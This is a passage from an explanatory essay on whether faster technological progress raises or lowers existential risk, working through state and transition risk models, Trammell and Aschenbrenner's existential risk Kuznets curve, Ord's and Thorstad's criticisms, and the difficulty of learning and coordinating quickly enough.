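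The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, which nothing in the model explains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that, if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, the case for speeding it up rests, on this model alone, on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Elsewhere in the paper, they try to explain the fall by modelling richer societies as spending more on safety.

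### Why stopping is fatal in this model

If progress stops for good, A and the hazard rate stay constant. Catastrophe is then certain to happen eventually, even if later technology would have made the world safe.

Returning the world to an earlier state would not reduce the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through most of the past century's nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialization and biological hazards again. If the world were set back enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

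The word "fatal", like "inevitable", doesn't specify when the disaster would happen. If technology stopped at a level with a hazard rate of one in a million per year, humanity would have an even chance of surviving another 693,000 years. That is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* is known for certain to have existed, and natural hazards might by then be the larger danger. Stopping at such a safe level would therefore be a much smaller mistake than stopping at a dangerous one.

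The model also leaves out ways of lowering the hazard rate without new technology. Since 1986 governments have cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 to about 12,000, even as weapons engineering kept improving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define technology broadly enough to include some ideas about how to avoid war, but two governments' willingness to disarm is hard to count as a technology. People who stopped inventing could still disarm, sign treaties and guard laboratories better. These measures would have to keep lowering the risk towards zero to prevent eventual catastrophe, which seems very difficult, but they could delay it for a long time.

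### When the danger comes from the steps

Later in the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well as its level. Leaving out the effect of safety spending, their formula has this form:

$$\delta=f(A)\left(\frac{dA}{dt}\right)^{\zeta}$$

Here *f*(A) represents how dangerous it is to introduce the technologies found at level A, and the exponent ζ, the Greek letter zeta, determines how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed. To get the risk per unit of technology, they again divide by speed:

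$$\frac{\delta}{dA/dt}=f(A)\left(\frac{dA}{dt}\right)^{\zeta-1}$$

The hazard rate per year goes up with speed whenever ζ is above zero. Risk per unit of technology goes up only when ζ is above 1. Doubling the speed has these effects:

| ζ | Hazard rate per year | Risk per unit of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
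| 1.5 | 2.83 times as high | 1.41 times as high |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubles |

When ζ is zero, the formula reduces to the state-risk model. When ζ is 1, each step carries a fixed risk regardless of when people take it or how many other steps they take at the same time. The economist Charles Jones makes this assumption in what he calls a Russian roulette model of technology. Ten pulls of the trigger carry the same total risk whether they happen in one afternoon or over ten years. Under this assumption, faster progress brings a possible catastrophe forward without making it more likely.

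Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two examples of transition risk: work at a frontier virology laboratory, and building an AI system whose effects are unknown but immediate. Neither example has an obvious value of ζ. It should be close to 1 if laboratories work independently and each experiment is equally dangerous. It could be lower if one risky trial can test several inventions together, or higher if faster work leaves people less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ, which probably differs between technologies. Their result is therefore more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for settling whether progress should be faster.

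If transition risk is the only danger, stopping is the safest choice because nobody takes any further steps. This is true even when ζ is below 1, in which case slowing down increases the total risk. A civilization that slows down still takes every step eventually, so proposals to slow research and proposals to end it need separate arguments.

Some recent models of AI development include both risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assigns state risk to each month spent at a given capability and step risk to each gain in capability. The step risk depends on how far capability advances, not how fast, which is equivalent to setting ζ to 1. In the paper's reference scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent, and the two risks contribute equally to a cumulative risk of about 1.39. If nothing else changed, halving the speed would double the state risk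 and raise the probability of catastrophe to 87.5 per cent, while doubling the speed would halve the state risk and lower the probability to about 65 per cent.

Slower development also gives safety researchers more time to work before each level arrives. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level by about 0.36. During a pause there is no step risk, and the state risk continues but shrinks as researchers learn more. At that rate of learning, delay can easily lower the total risk. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which gives almost exactly the same figure, derives it by fitting the model to a judgement about risk, not by measuring what safety research achieves. The 75 per cent is also an input to the models, so neither paper is independent evidence that AI is that dangerous.

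### A hundred years and one step

Suppose that a civilization faces a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years, and then introduces a technology that ends this risk permanently. Introducing it carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving both is:

$$e^{-0.1}\times 0.95\approx 0.860$$

If the civilization takes the same step after 50 years, its chance of survival is *e* to the power of −0.05, multiplied by 0.95, or about 90.4 per cent. Halving its exposure to the state risk has raised that chance by a little over four percentage points.

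Hurrying may also make the step more dangerous. In this example, the gain from speed disappears if the step risk nearly doubles, from 5 per cent to about 9.6 per cent. At 15 per cent, the faster civilization has only an 81 per cent chance of survival.

The comparison looks less favourable to speed for someone deciding whether to wait one more year. An extra year adds 0.1 per cent of state risk. Preparation during that year offsets this if it lowers the step risk from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent, which seems achievable while useful preparation remains to be done. If the state risk were 1 per cent a year, preparation would have to lower the step risk to about 4 per cent. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the present world is fairly safe and the next step is dangerous. Bostrom thinks this describes the period before superintelligent machines. According to *Superintelligence 27*,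 part of an online reading group's guide to his book, this is a big reason why he considers fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable.

A civilization that never takes the step does better at first. Its chance of surviving to year 100 is 90.5 per cent, compared with 86.0 per cent for the one that takes the step in that year. It falls behind only after about 151 years, when its chance of survival drops below 86.0 per cent. Someone who puts little weight on people living more than 150 years from now could reasonably prefer to leave the technology alone.

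The example favors speed because it assumes the step ends the state risk completely. If the technology left the yearly risk unchanged, getting it early would not reduce the total risk. If it added a new yearly risk, getting it early would expose people to that risk for longer.

When a civilization has several dangerous technologies ahead of it, their order may matter more than the speed at which they arrive. Suppose three technologies each carry a 5 per cent risk of destroying the civilization, and one of them makes the other two harmless if its own introduction goes well. A civilization that introduces that technology first has a 95 per cent chance of surviving all three. If it introduces that technology last, its chance is 0.95 cubed, or about 86 per cent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes this as one argument for creating superintelligence sooner, since an aligned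 system, one that reliably pursues what people want, could help humanity through the other transitions. The argument is weaker if introducing AI earlier makes it riskier. In this example, the advantage of introducing it first disappears once the AI risk rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

### The safest speed

The ζ formula and the state-risk model can be combined to find the speed at which total risk is lowest. Let *r* be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. State risk over a given stretch of technology is *a*/*r*, because a faster civilization spends less time there. If ζ is 2, transition risk over the same stretch is *b* × *r*. The total is:

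$$R(r)=\frac{a}{r}+br$$

At very low speeds the first term becomes huge, and at very high speeds the second does. The total is lowest where the slope, −*a*/*r*² + *b*, is zero, which happens at:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

Suppose the stretch would take 100 years at today's speed, with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, so that *a* is 0.1. Let *b* be 0.025, another invented figure. The safest speed is then the square root of 4, or twice today's:

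| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.2125 | 80.9% |
| Today's | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| Twice today's | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| Four times today's | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 88.2% |
| Eight times today's | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0.2125 | 80.9% |

If *b* were 0.4, the safest speed would be half of today's. Two people who accept this model could therefore disagree about whether progress is too slow or too fast simply because they estimate the ratio of *a* to *b* differently.

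In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give this trade-off more prominence. They criticize earlier economic work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, and argue that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk, as it does between half and twice today's speed in the table. Above it, people have to choose between more consumption and less risk.

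For the safest speed to be finite, the hazard rate must be strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, a condition quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business website. This means that each further increase in speed raises the hazard rate by more than the last one did. In the earlier formula, this happens when ζ is above 1. Even then, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest speed stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

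2PM infers that slowing progress usually makes civilization more likely to fail once danger exists. That doesn't follow, because the safest speed could be above zero and still well below today's. A safest speed above zero counts against a permanent halt. An argument against a slowdown would also need evidence that the world is not already moving faster than the safest speed, which the model cannot provide.

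### Whether progress also brings the end forward

A faster civilization might lose something even if it is just as likely to survive. Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that the value of speeding up progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity.

Ord considers what would happen if people reached every future achievement one year sooner. Suppose humanity has three years left, worth 1, 2 and 3 because life keeps improving, for a total of 6. Advancing progress by a year means people skip the first year's conditions and start with the second's. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date regardless of technology, those three years are worth 2, 3 and 4 instead, for a total of 9. Ord calls this kind of end *exogenous*. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog reply to his essay, describes it as one that comes on a particular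 calendar date.

If humanity's own technology causes the end, the end is *endogenous* and also comes a year sooner. People then get only the years worth 2 and 3, for a total of 5, having skipped the first year without replacing it. Ord shows that in this case the loss always outweighs the gain, however quickly life improves, because the rest of history is the same sequence moved forward by a year.

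This is compatible with the finding that faster progress lowers state risk, because the two arguments hold different things fixed. In Ord's endogenous case, the catastrophe occurs at a certain level of technology, so skipping a year makes it no less likely. With a state risk, the skipped year would itself have been dangerous. If its hazard rate was 0.1 per cent, skipping it raises the chance of reaching the years that follow by about one part in 1,000. Skipping it is worthwhile if the rest of humanity's future is worth more than about 1,000 years like the one skipped. Ord's loss is therefore decisive mainly when the danger is a transition risk with ζ equal to 1, because faster progress then does not lower the risk.

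This is a serious problem for anyone who supports faster progress for its very long-run benefits, but someone who supports it to cure diseases for people alive today can mostly set the argument aside. Ord concludes only that people know too little about how progress and extinction are connected to be confident that faster progress is good overall.

In both his thought experiment and the state-risk model, everything advances together, which no real policy achieves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration of everything that affects the hazard rate. A government can double its spending on biotechnology, but it cannot make treaties, courts and public understanding develop twice as fast. If weapons arrive sooner and the defences against them do not, people are exposed for longer. Unless researchers can learn much more about how progress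 affects extinction, Ord suggests concentrating on advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

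## Whether growing wealth makes civilization safer

The state-risk model does not explain why the hazard rate might eventually fall towards zero, but economists have proposed a reason. People who already have plenty gain little from having more, so a richer society should be willing to give up more income to stay alive. The time of perils could then end because people had become rich enough to pay for safety.

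### Jones's game of Russian roulette

Charles Jones develops this argument in *Life and Growth* (2016). In a draft of the paper, Jones (2013) starts with a simple model in which each generation only decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction *ḡ*, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills that generation. Without research, consumption stays at its present level *c* and there is no disaster.

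Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how much people value extra consumption. Jones uses a standard formula for utility, the economist's measure of well-being:

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Death counts as zero utility. The exponent γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less, and utility can never exceed the ceiling *ū*.

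To a close approximation, a generation should do research as long as:

$$\bar g>\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here *u′*(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The last fraction is therefore the value of a period of a person's life divided by their consumption in that period. If this ratio keeps rising as people get richer, the condition eventually fails and research should stop.

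The utility formula also gives the largest risk of death that people should accept to double their consumption. In the table, when γ is 1 or 2, life is just worth living at a consumption level of 1. When γ is 0.5, life is worth living at any level, so the units make no difference.

| Consumption before the gamble | Acceptable risk if γ = 0.5 | If γ = 1 | If γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 50% | 33% |
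| 10 | 29% | 23% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 29% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 9% | 0.05% |

If γ is below 1, people keep gambling however rich they become. Jones points out in an earlier draft (2011) that if the disaster would kill everyone, such a society is certain to end in one. If γ is 1 or more, the risk people accept falls towards zero as they grow richer, so they eventually stop gambling and survive, provided disaster has not already struck. Jones gives the example of someone who already has sushi for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack, and for whom an extra day of life is worth more than having sushi for breakfast too.

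Stopping all research is an artificial choice, since some research saves lives. Jones therefore adds a second model in which scientists can work on ideas that raise consumption or reduce mortality. As people get richer, more scientists move to the life-saving ideas. Consumption might then grow by 1 per cent a year instead of 4, but growth never stops. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift a "pivot to safety" and describes such models as consistent with the data.

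As Americans have grown richer, the share of national income they spend on health care has risen from about 5 per cent in 1960 to about 18 per cent now. But medical treatment mostly benefits the patient, whereas preventing a global catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing. Jones mentions that existential risks could create this mismatch between who pays and who benefits, but sets it aside because he wants to know what the best allocation would be.

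### A planner who pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same idea to existential catastrophe. They imagine a single planner who decides how much consumption the whole world should give up for safety:

$$C=Ax,\qquad \delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$$

The level of technology, *A*, is now also the most that people could consume. The planner chooses *x*, the share of this maximum that people do consume. If *x* is 0.9, people give up a tenth of what they could consume, perhaps by banning a profitable but dangerous process or by paying for protection, such as a system for detecting pandemics.

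| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Technology, measured by the most that people could consume | Starts at 2 |
| *g* | Growth rate of technology | 2% a year |
| δ̄ | Hazard rate when *A* and *x* are both 1 | 0.012% a year |
| α | Percentage rise in the hazard rate when technology grows by 1% and *x* stays the same | 1 |
| β | Percentage fall in the hazard rate when people cut *x* by 1% | 2 |
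| γ | How quickly extra consumption loses its value | 1.5 |
| ρ | Rate at which the planner discounts the future | 2% a year |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that α is above zero, which means technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. They want to know whether wealth could make people safe even if inventions, on balance, do not.

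That is possible only if β is larger than α. With the values in the table, doubling *A* doubles the hazard rate, and halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. If people do both, they consume as much as before and the hazard rate halves. A society can therefore become safer without becoming poorer by spending all its new wealth on safety. If α were 3, doubling *A* would multiply the hazard rate by eight and halving *x* would still only quarter it, so the hazard rate would double even if people gave up everything they had gained. They could then survive only if consumption shrank towards nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

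They also assume that β is above 1, so safety spending has diminishing returns. When β is 2, cutting *x* from 1 to 0.9 removes 19 per cent of the original hazard, but cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 removes only 3 per cent.

Nothing guarantees that β exceeds α. In Bostrom's easy nukes scenario, people would have to give up glass, electricity and city life, and it is hard to see how getting richer would make it safe to bring them back. A formula in which danger grows smoothly with technology also leaves out sudden jumps like this one. The argument from wealth therefore works best for dangers that people can reduce by spending more, and it mostly excludes the worst black balls by assumption.

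### Why the hazard rate rises and then falls

Once the planner has started paying for safety, the best choice of *x* satisfies a simple equation:

$$C^{1-\gamma}=\beta\,\delta\,v$$

The left side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption today. The right side is the loss from the extra danger, where *v* is the value of civilization's future.

At first, people are poor enough that the left side is larger even when *x* is 1. Giving up any consumption for safety would do more harm than good, so the planner uses every new technology in full and the hazard rate rises by α × *g*, or 2 per cent a year. As people get richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable and the future becomes more valuable. Eventually the two sides are equal, and from then on the planner keeps lowering *x* to hold them equal.

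If γ is 1 or more, the hazard rate rises with technology and later falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an *existential risk Kuznets curve*. The name comes from the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Economists later used the same curve for pollution.

How far and how fast the hazard rate falls depends on γ. Rearranging the equation gives:

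$$\delta=\frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}$$

If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so the value of the future does too. As consumption grows, the numerator shrinks exponentially, and the hazard rate shrinks with it. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the numerator, so the hazard rate settles at a constant. If γ equals 1, the numerator is always 1 and the value of the future grows in proportion to time. The hazard rate then falls like 1/*t*, which is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ is greater than 1.

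These are the long-run results with the simulation's other values:

| γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | None |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/*t* | None |
| 1.1 | Halves about every 730 years | Above zero |
| 1.5 | Halves about every 170 years | Above zero |
| 2 | Halves about every 100 years | Above zero |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics. Economists infer such figures from choices people make at today's incomes, for instance about saving, work and risk, but the theorem is about people vastly richer than anyone alive. Their utility might flatten out as the formula assumes, or new technology might give them new things worth having, so that extra consumption would lose its value more slowly. A γ only slightly above 1 would make survival possible in principle but leave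 the hazard rate high for many centuries.

Growth also has to continue. With γ at 1.5, even technology that grew as the fifth power of time would be too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe. In the long run, *x*, the share of potential consumption that people keep, falls by about 1.2 per cent a year, or about 70 per cent over a century. People would still get richer, because consumption would grow by 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2. But they would eventually spend almost everything they could consume on safety, which no society does now, and voters might not agree to that even if it were the best policy.

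### The simulated curve

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the point 75 years later as the present. By then the hazard rate has reached 0.1 per cent a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change. The rate peaks about 25 years after that and then declines. From the present onward, the probability of survival is about 65 per cent.

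This is an illustration, not an estimate of humanity's chances of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose δ̄, α and β to reproduce Stern's figure and to make the curve turn at about year 100, partly so that the graph would be clear. Other values would give very different chances.

More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because the hazard rate falls so slowly. A 65 per cent chance of survival means a cumulative hazard of about 0.43, and the 25 years before the peak contribute only about 0.03 of that. A time of perils like this one would last for centuries.

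One unrealistic feature of the model is that nobody gives up anything for safety until the hazard rate peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of world output. They think this greatly understates the sacrifice, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and the work people do mainly to prevent smaller disasters. They also show that a slightly different formula would let safety spending begin earlier without changing the long-run result.

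In the model, safety spending protects people only at the time they pay for it. Research can be different, because knowledge gained now also reduces later risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that AI safety work should therefore be concentrated early in a period of rapid AI progress, relative to the computing power that serves customers. It contrasts this with the growth models, in which safety spending comes later, when society is richer. The result also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the period does. Even so, it is a good reason not to conclude from the Kuznets curve that safety work should wait until everyone is rich.

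Trammell and Aschenbrenner also use the simulation to model faster progress as a sudden ten-year jump in technology, which makes *A* about 22 per cent larger. This raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the ten skipped years carried a total risk of only about 1.1 per cent.

Safety spending also changes the result for transition risk. Without it, faster progress lowers total transition risk only if ζ, which measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to speed, is below 1. If the planner is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. The threshold is higher partly because the same spending can protect against several dangers at once. For example, a system that monitors wastewater for new diseases protects people equally well whether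 two risky experiments happen in the same year or in different years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overstates this advantage. Two laboratories working at the same time still need two sets of safety equipment. So the new threshold is a reason to think acceleration could be safer than it looks without policy, but it is weak evidence about any particular technology.

### Thorstad's criticism

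David Thorstad complains that writers assert the time of perils hypothesis with little defence. His complaint matters beyond the question of speed, because the value of preventing a catastrophe today depends heavily on what happens afterwards.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to complete about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds a 0.01 chance of completing this century and, on average, four more after it. That is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 centuries, or about five years. If the risk were 2 per cent in every century, the same cut would add about 50 years. Preventing a catastrophe now is therefore less valuable when the risk is high and permanent, because another catastrophe will probably happen soon anyway. But if the risk is 20 per cent this century and only 0.1 per cent in every later century, the same cut adds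 about 1,000 years. The argument that the present is very dangerous and that reducing the danger is overwhelmingly important depends on the danger being temporary.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, according to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. He was responding to a 2020 version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, in which the hazard rate depended on how much people consumed. Thorstad objected that the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. If so, a society that consumes less to be safe may not reduce them.

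Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. In it, the hazard rate rises with technology even if consumption stays the same, so the model includes the danger Thorstad had in mind. This largely answers his specific objection but only partly answers his broader complaint, because the time of perils still depends on β > α and γ > 1. There is some evidence that γ > 1, at least for present incomes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume β > α mainly because survival would otherwise be impossible, and they have not shown that it holds.

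### Rivals instead of a planner

Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, made a different objection in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 forum post that introduced Aschenbrenner's first draft. Shulman pointed out that if the world decided collectively how much to spend on fighting nuclear wars, it would spend nothing and there would be no nuclear arsenals. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear that rivals will conquer or overtake them, and they can fear this however rich they are. On his view, a model with a single planner leaves out most of the problem.

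Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar qualification in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect existential risk to follow a Kuznets curve unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it.

Even without a planner, growing wealth could still end the danger if the only obstacle were free-riding. Suppose that ten equally large countries each choose their own *x* and care only about their own citizens. A country that makes a sacrifice pays the whole cost and gets a tenth of the benefit, so each country tolerates more danger than a planner would. The equation for the hazard rate becomes:

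$$\delta=\frac{10\,C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}$$

With free-riding alone, the hazard rate still follows a Kuznets curve and falls towards zero as consumption grows, but it begins to fall much later. If the simulation's other values stay the same, then by a rough calculation the rate peaks in about a century instead of 25 years, and the chance of survival is about 10 per cent instead of 65.

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gave two reasons to expect too little spending on preventing extinction: protection is a global public good, and many of the people it would benefit have not been born yet. The planner model produces a Kuznets curve even when the planner gives future generations little weight, because the result holds at any discount rate, but a less patient planner starts paying for safety later.

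Rivalry is a harder problem than free-riding. If a dangerous technology makes a country more secure against its rivals, and this security is worth as much to a rich country as to a poor one, then the benefit of taking the risk stays the same as people get richer. The value of the future still has a ceiling when γ is above 1, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain. Rich countries have more to lose from a war, which may make their leaders more careful. But the deepest cuts in nuclear arsenals began when relations between the superpowers improved, while the Soviet economy was failing. That fits Shulman's view better than the view that countries disarm once they are rich enough.

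The evidence on pollution is also mixed. Many rich countries have cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, which does much of its damage near its source. But global emissions of carbon dioxide, which affect everyone, are still near their highest level. Wealth seems to improve safety most reliably when the people who pay for precautions also get most of the benefit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result could weaken or reverse if policy is far from optimal, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that it is. They reply that governments need only adopt near-optimal policy eventually. They argue that slower progress would reduce the total risk only if policy failed severely enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of becoming rich sooner. This states the condition fairly, but rivalry between great powers has been both severe and lasting. They also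 stress that their argument doesn't support opposition to regulating dangerous technology, since a rich society in their model is safer because it regulates strictly.

Their own example shows that faster technological growth can make survival impossible if safety measures do not respond to it. Suppose the hazard rate is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving.

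The ten-year leap becomes harmful for the same reason. The gain of 0.7 percentage points requires governments to start restricting dangerous technologies ten years earlier than they otherwise would. If they kept to the original dates, the hazard rate would be about 22 per cent higher in every future year. Cumulative risk would rise from 0.43 to about 0.53, and the chance of survival would fall from 65 to about 59 per cent, a loss roughly eight times as large as the gain.

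## Why fast transitions leave less time to learn and coordinate

A leap in technology is harmful if safety measures arrive no sooner than they would have without it. This may happen because people need time to learn what a technology does, agree on rules for it and build defences, and much of this work can't go faster just because technology does. Where it can't, faster progress makes each new technology riskier to introduce (ζ > 1 in the earlier formula).

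### Learning before a technology takes hold

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change or abandon it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Faster adoption worsens the dilemma if the harm takes a fixed time to appear. Suppose a building material causes disease 20 years after exposure, as asbestos often does. By the time doctors see the first cases, the number of buildings containing it will have grown fourfold if it doubles every ten years, and about 1,000-fold if it doubles every two years.

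People can also be slow to act on dangers they already know about. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, soon after companies began to sell it, but the last country to allow it in cars stopped only in 2021. Industry can sometimes replace even a widely used technology, as it did fairly quickly with CFCs once governments insisted. Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem, and recommended choosing technologies that people can easily correct after a mistake. That is good advice for most inventions, but it doesn't work for one whose first serious mistake destroys civilization.

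AI developers already have trouble learning quickly enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its systems could help people make biological weapons. It calls the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish (Anthropic, 2026). The 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues had the same problem.

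### How long to wait

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each industry can use an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology is dangerous, it starts to cause damage at an unpredictable time in every industry that uses it. Some industries can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot. Each year without damage makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous.

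An industry should switch once the extra output is worth the risk of getting stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman give a formula in their online appendix for the largest damage worth risking, *L*, measured as a multiple of the industry's output. Rearranged and slightly simplified, it is:

$$Q_N-Q_O=p\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(L-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now, where *Q* is output and the subscripts stand for new and old. The right side is the expected cost. The probability that the technology is dangerous is *p*, λ is the yearly chance that the damage begins if it is, and η is the chance that the industry then can't switch back. The bracket is the loss if it can't, which is all the future output it would have had from the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new one produces. The growth rates are *g*, and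 ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

In the table, the new technology starts out 25 per cent more productive, and the old one grows by 1 per cent a year. The discount rate is 6 per cent, λ is 5 per cent, and both η and the initial value of *p* are 50 per cent. All these figures are invented.

| Years without damage | Chance that the technology is dangerous | *L* if the new technology grows by 2% a year | *L* if it grows by 5% a year |
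|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 38% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 27% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 12% | 6.8 | 3.8 |

Industries that could do little damage should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as the evidence improves. In the paper's example, an industry that could cause damage worth twice its output should wait about 15 years if the technology grows slowly and about 22 years if it grows quickly. The wait is longer even though faster growth makes the technology more valuable, because if the damage grows at the same rate, faster growth also greatly increases the loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. Raising growth from 2 to 5 per cent quadruples the present value of the future damage.

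The result reverses under other assumptions. Faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner if the damage would be smaller than the industry's output, and it can be if the damage stays the same size while productivity rises. If every industry can switch back at once (η = 0), each should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. The model also assumes that evidence arrives over time, however few industries use the technology. If people could learn only by using it, they would learn nothing by waiting.

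Firms that pay for only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. A rule that treats all industries alike helps, but it usually can't produce the best result because the right waiting time differs between industries. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes a combination that might produce it, a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many scenarios, making firms liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance. That may well be right for ordinary harms, but liability deters much less when the damage exceeds everything a firm owns, and not at all when nobody would survive to sue.

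Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is about the use of a technology, not its invention, and their worst case is a lasting loss in some industries. The argument therefore supports waiting before putting a new system in charge of power grids more directly than it supports slowing research. Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, which strengthens the argument for caution. But nobody would survive to learn from it, so the evidence would have to come from smaller accidents or from theory.

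### When protection takes longer than the warning

Even if people know about a danger, they still have to agree on what to do. Bostrom points out that governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions to carry them out. Holdouts and domestic opposition can add decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

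The time available may be much shorter. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory published an article last week and that a blogger is about to explain how anyone could use the result for mass murder. There might then be only hours or days of warning, while a policing system able to stop the attacks would take years to build. People might even need protection before the danger is clear to everyone. That can happen if the evidence leaves room for denial, or if those who understand the danger can't explain it without spreading the instructions.

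Bostrom thinks there are weak grounds for expecting a worse danger to produce a faster response. Both superpowers accepted during the Cold War that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A more dangerous technology might increase the reward for cheating as well as the will to cooperate.

The Covid-19 pandemic suggests that emergencies can speed up research a great deal but do less to speed up international agreements. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines by the end of that year, when development had usually taken about a decade. Governments didn't adopt an international agreement on pandemics until May 2025.

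Faster technological progress gives countries less warning of a new weapon, but it doesn't necessarily speed up the negotiation of a treaty to control it. If a treaty takes ten years and a country would have 12 years' warning at today's pace, it has two years to spare. If technology moves three times as fast and the treaty still takes ten years, the country has only four years' warning and the treaty comes six years late. Regulation scholars call this general difficulty the pacing problem, as Winter and Bullock explain in *Radical Optionality*.

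In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They ask readers to imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The 13 days of the Cuban Missile Crisis would last about 31 hours, and the world would have 18 months instead of 15 years to restrict CFCs after discovering their danger. A government elected for four years would face 40 years' worth of inventions.

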